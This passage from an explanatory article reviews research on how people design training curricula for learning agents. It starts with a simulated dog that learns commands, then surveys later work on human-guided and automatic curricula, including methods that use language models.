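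A language model trained on billions of words learns very differently from the dog, so these results don't predict what shuffling would do to the workers' curricula. Testing this would have been easy, because the simulated trainers could have taught the dog each shuffled curriculum, with no need to recruit more people.

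## What can human-guided training take from the way people choose tasks?

The workers' preference for target concepts was the only habit that Peng and colleagues linked to faster learning, and they built it into the dog's algorithm in the 2018 article. The original dog learned what words meant from its practice tasks but ignored the fact that a person had chosen them. The modified dog also uses that choice as evidence about the final task, so if a curriculum keeps returning to the yellow room, it infers that the final task probably involves the yellow room.

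### Turning a habit into a better first guess

During practice, the new program keeps track of the concepts in each command. When the dog reaches the target task, the program finds the concept that came up most often. It computes the probability of each possible task as before and then multiplies it by a weight. Let *N* be the number of tasks possible in the house and *M* the number that don't involve the most-taught concept. Tasks that involve the concept get the weight

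*b* = (1 + *M* × *B*) / *N*,

where *B* is a constant that the team set at 0.1. All other tasks get *b* − *B*.

Suppose that 20 tasks are possible and the dog considers them equally likely, at 5% each. (The target house allows about this many, because the dog could go to any of five rooms or take any of three objects to any of them.) Four of the 20 tasks involve the yellow room. If the curriculum taught "yellow room" most, *M* is 16 and *b* is 2.6/20, or 0.13. The four yellow-room tasks get a weight of 0.13 each, and the other 16 get 0.03 each. After the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the probability of the true task, taking the bag to the yellow room, rises from 5% to 13%. If the curriculum taught "blue room" most, the four blue-room tasks rise to 13% each and the true task falls to 3%.

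This is a fairly gentle push, changing the odds between a favored task and an unfavored one from even to 13:3, or about 4.3:1. In the earlier example of a trainer who is wrong 20% of the time, one reward moved the odds to 4:1. So a helpful curriculum gives the dog about as much information as one well-placed reward before it takes a step, and a misleading one takes about one such reward to correct. Teaching both target concepts the same number of times adds little. The published program then favors only tasks that involve both concepts. The true task is the only one of the 20 that does, and its probability rises to 14.5%.

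The weights depend on the practice tasks and ignore the words of the target command. This worked in the study because every worker could see the target command while choosing tasks. If a user taught "yellow room" repeatedly only because the simplest house had one, and then asked for something in the blue room, the weights would bias the dog toward the yellow room.

The formula can also fail in bigger houses. With *B* at 0.1, the weight for the other tasks falls to zero once ten tasks involve the favored concept. A house with nine movable objects would have ten yellow-room tasks, so every task elsewhere would start with a probability of zero. The dog updates its beliefs by multiplying, so those probabilities would stay at zero whatever feedback it received. With more objects, the weight would be negative. A smaller *B* would avoid this, but Peng and colleagues report results only for 0.1.

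### A test on the same curricula

The team reran the workers' curricula with the modified algorithm, using the harder target layout. Under all three simulated trainers, the dog needed less feedback on the target task than it had with the original algorithm (p well below 0.01), though the size of the reduction depended on the trainer. Total feedback fell by the same amount, because the new rule applies only to the target task.

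Peng and colleagues then compared the workers' curricula with the random ones using the modified dog. The workers' curricula again led to less feedback on the target task under every trainer. The team also plotted total feedback for the two groups, but the article doesn't say whether the workers' curricula still needed more than the random ones.

The test is somewhat circular. The team noticed the habit in these curricula, wrote a rule to exploit it, and tried the rule on the same curricula with the same target. Since most of the workers' curricula concentrated on target concepts, the rule was bound to guess right fairly often. The random curricula concentrated less on those concepts, so part of the rule's advantage in that comparison only reflects that people chose target concepts more often than chance. An independent test would have used new participants and a different target command.

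The program uses only one of people's habits, though the article's abstract describes the change as incorporating "the principles people use when designing curricula." The program has no rule about isolating complexity or starting with simple houses, for example. Peng and colleagues left other patterns for future work.

### Could people learn to choose better tasks?

The team also suggested improving the interface to guide non-experts toward better designs. There was already good evidence that guidance can work. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) asked 160 online workers to teach a simulated robot to recognize a type of cartoon face. An "angry" face, for example, had slanted brows and a downturned mouth, and the harder versions had 14 other features that didn't matter.

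The best way to teach this takes four examples. The teacher shows one angry face, then another with all 14 irrelevant features reversed, which proves that none of them matters. Two more faces, each with a different relevant feature changed, show that both are necessary. In general, a concept with *r* relevant features out of *n* takes *r* + 2 examples, or *n* + 1 if every feature is relevant.

Half of the workers got these steps as instructions, and the other half had only an incentive to teach well. After workers had given as many examples as the best method requires, the robot's average accuracy was 82% with the instructions and 39% without. Of the 80 workers with instructions, 41 eventually gave the robot enough information to identify the concept, compared with 17 of the 80 without them. Even with the instructions, only 17 workers followed the steps perfectly, although 57 reported no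 problems. In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz gave looser advice, to vary the angry faces widely and make the others almost angry. This advice helped, but less than the steps did.

These workers chose labeled examples, which is simpler than choosing tasks. The researchers also knew the best method in advance, but nobody has worked out the best curriculum for the dog, so an interface could only offer rules of thumb. The rule with the most support is to teach the words in the target command. Teaching this rule would also make the modified algorithm's assumption true more often, because more people would teach target concepts most often.

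Narvekar, Peng, Taylor and colleagues still found very little work on non-expert designers in their 2020 survey, even though people had made most curricula for reinforcement learning by hand. Peng and colleagues had hoped to let participants create new tasks and see a score for their designs. Later studies have tried limited versions of both.

In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022) let people adjust a task while the agent was learning. At ten evenly spaced points in training, the user looked at the agent's progress and made the task easier, made it harder or left it alone. In one game, the agent had to get over a wall. An automatic curriculum that raised the wall at fixed intervals did badly, because the agent got used to jumping low walls and failed to adapt when it needed a box to get over a high one.

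Zeng and colleagues show two human-guided runs of this game, and both did much better than the automatic curriculum. But only one clearly beat an agent trained without any curriculum, while the other ended up level with it. The researchers acknowledge that they had few users. The automatic curriculum was also a weak baseline, since it raised the wall whether or not the agent was keeping up. Still, the people who designed curricula for the dog had much less control than these users, because they could change a curriculum only after watching all of it.

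A robot can also show people what a good sequence looks like. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), Hou, Eiben and colleagues had 26 people use a joystick to show a simulated robot arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. Each person chose ten starting positions for the cube, then the robot chose ten, then the person chose ten more. For one group, the robot chose positions near the goal first and then gradually farther away. For the other, it chose positions where it was most uncertain.

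When robots were trained on people's own choices, their median improvement from the first set to the last was 15 percentage points in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the other. About 54% of the easy-to-hard group said they had switched to choosing situations of increasing difficulty. In the end, the median success rate was 90% for the easy-to-hard group's robots and 0% for the other group's, but the two groups' robots also used different learning algorithms, so this gap is weak evidence about the teaching. The 15-point gain is a fairer measure, though some of it may come from participants getting used to the joystick, since no group practiced without guidance. Only eight of the participants had no experience with machine learning.

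People may also read a lot into an agent's movements as it learns. For *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues showed 43 people videos of two agents at the beginning, middle and end of learning. They sorted the viewers' 832 statements about what was happening into four themes, which they describe as anthropomorphized: the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. They didn't test whether people who understood an agent better would choose better tasks for it, which is what a designer of training interfaces would most want to know.

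One study also gives some reason to doubt people's instincts about practice. Dahmani, Yiu and Gopnik (2025), in *Children Spontaneously Design Curricula to Tackle Challenging Tasks*, gave 33 young children and 44 adults up to ten tries at a hard level of a video game. Some could choose easier levels to practice on, and others had to stay on the hard one. Among the children, 78.6% of those who chose their own practice eventually won, compared with 94.4% of those who had no choice. For adults, the figures were 70% and 100%, though the adults who chose their own practice explained the game better afterward.

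These people were choosing tasks for themselves, not for a machine, but the result resembles that of the dog, whose practice often took more feedback than it saved. Even a sensible curriculum can add unnecessary work when direct practice is effective.

### Are people still needed to choose tasks?

The team also proposed building the principles people follow when choosing tasks into programs that create practice tasks automatically. Later researchers have mostly automated task creation in other ways, by measuring what the agent doesn't know or by using a language model.

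David Roberts, one of the dog studies' authors, took the first approach. In *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications* (2025), Satici, Wang and Roberts compare the agent's choices with those of a reference policy that already performs well. For each situation, they calculate

*D* = Σ *P*(true) log [*P*(true) / *P*(learned)],

where the two *P*s are the probabilities that the reference and the agent give to an action, and the sum runs over all actions. *D* is zero when the two agree. The next practice task starts where *D* is large. One version gets the reference from a trained teacher program. The other estimates *D* with a model trained on a smaller version of the game, so it needs no teacher for the full one.

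The team tested both versions in a grid game in which the agent had to pick up a key and open a lock without falling into a pit. Over 25 runs, the version without a teacher learned faster on average than an earlier automatic method, although the two confidence intervals overlapped. The earlier method also needed 245,000 training steps to choose its practice tasks. Satici and colleagues count these steps in one of their comparisons, whereas the dog studies did not count the work of choosing tasks.

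As with the dog, random practice was hard to beat. Curricula that started the agent at random places near its goals performed about as well as the new method, though training took much longer. The comparison included no curriculum designed by a person, although people had made the 15 practice tasks that the earlier method chose from.

In his dissertation, *Improving RL Efficiency via Online Autonomous Curricula based on Agent Uncertainty* (2025), Satici argues that automatic design saves the time people would spend creating tasks. He also tries to reduce the amount of feedback people give, which the dog studies did count. In his second method, the agent asks for a reward only when it is unsure and otherwise relies on its own prediction of the reward. This method matched or beat the alternatives with as few as 20% of the rewards. It doesn't require automatic task selection, so a person could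 choose the tasks and let the agent decide when to ask for feedback.

Language models bring general knowledge about which skills depend on others. In *Learning to Play Blackjack* (2025), Alasti, Celik and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash decide when a blackjack program could start using each of six moves. The program began by choosing only between taking another card and stopping, and gained more moves when the language model judged it ready. Over ten runs, its average win rate was 47.41%, compared with 43.97% for a program that had every move from the start. But the researchers had sorted the moves into three levels of difficulty by hand, so much of the curriculum was already in place. They didn't test a human schedule or a fixed one, so it isn't clear how much the language model's judgment contributed.

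Peter Stone, Taylor's coauthor on the soccer experiments, is part of a team that wants to remove this kind of help. In their paper *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits a long robot task into subgoals and writes a specification for each one. Established automatic methods then generate the practice, and the robot gets a reward only for completing a task.

The clearest results come from Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Before training, a language model estimated how much learning each goal would help with each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single target, the value of practicing a goal is the strength of the best chain of links from that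 goal to the target:

*D* = max (κⁿ × *C*₁ × *C*₂ × … × *C*ₙ).

Here the *C*s are the language model's estimates for the *n* links in the chain, and κ is a discount for longer chains. In an invented example, the target is to collect 64 pieces of wood, κ is 0.9, and the model's estimate is 0.8 for each of the links from 16 pieces to 32 and from 32 to 64. Practicing for 32 pieces is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and practicing for 16 is worth 0.9² × 0.8² ≈ 0.52. The agent mostly practices high-value goals on which its success rate has recently been changing. It therefore shifts toward the target as it masters the easier goals.

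After about 1.5 billion steps of training, the agent reached the game's dungeon in 44% of attempts, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. Without the language model, the same method succeeded in 2%, 0% and 0%. An agent that practiced only the target failed completely at all three, so a curriculum was essential here, unlike in the children's game. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the language model mostly made learning faster. The estimates didn't need to be perfect. Some of the benefit remained when Pappalardo and colleagues scrambled which goals the estimates referred to, partly because the scrambled versions sometimes still favored a useful first step.

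The language model does much the same job here as the workers did when they noticed that "bag" and "yellow room" mattered, but for 256 goals. That many goals would require judging more than 65,000 possible links, far more than anyone could ask of a paid online worker. Pappalardo and colleagues compared their method only with other automatic ones, so their results don't show whether the language model chooses better than a person would.

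Curricula designed by people can be compared directly with machine-generated ones. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) compared a tutorial designed by experienced researchers with one generated by an algorithm, using 30 people recruited to learn a grid game. Unlike in Taylor's studies, the learners were people and the designers were experts. To run a similar comparison for the dog, researchers could have a language model build curricula from the same 94 source tasks and compare them with the 80 workers' curricula.

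Even if the language model did better, people's choices could be useful as evidence of what they want. The automatic methods start with a target that the program can already check, such as an open lock or a furnace in place. The dog starts with a command it doesn't understand, and the modified algorithm works because the person choosing the tasks understands the command. A language model would know what "yellow room" means, so it wouldn't need this help with the dog's commands. It might still need help when a user wants something hard to put into words, such as a room tidied in a particular way.
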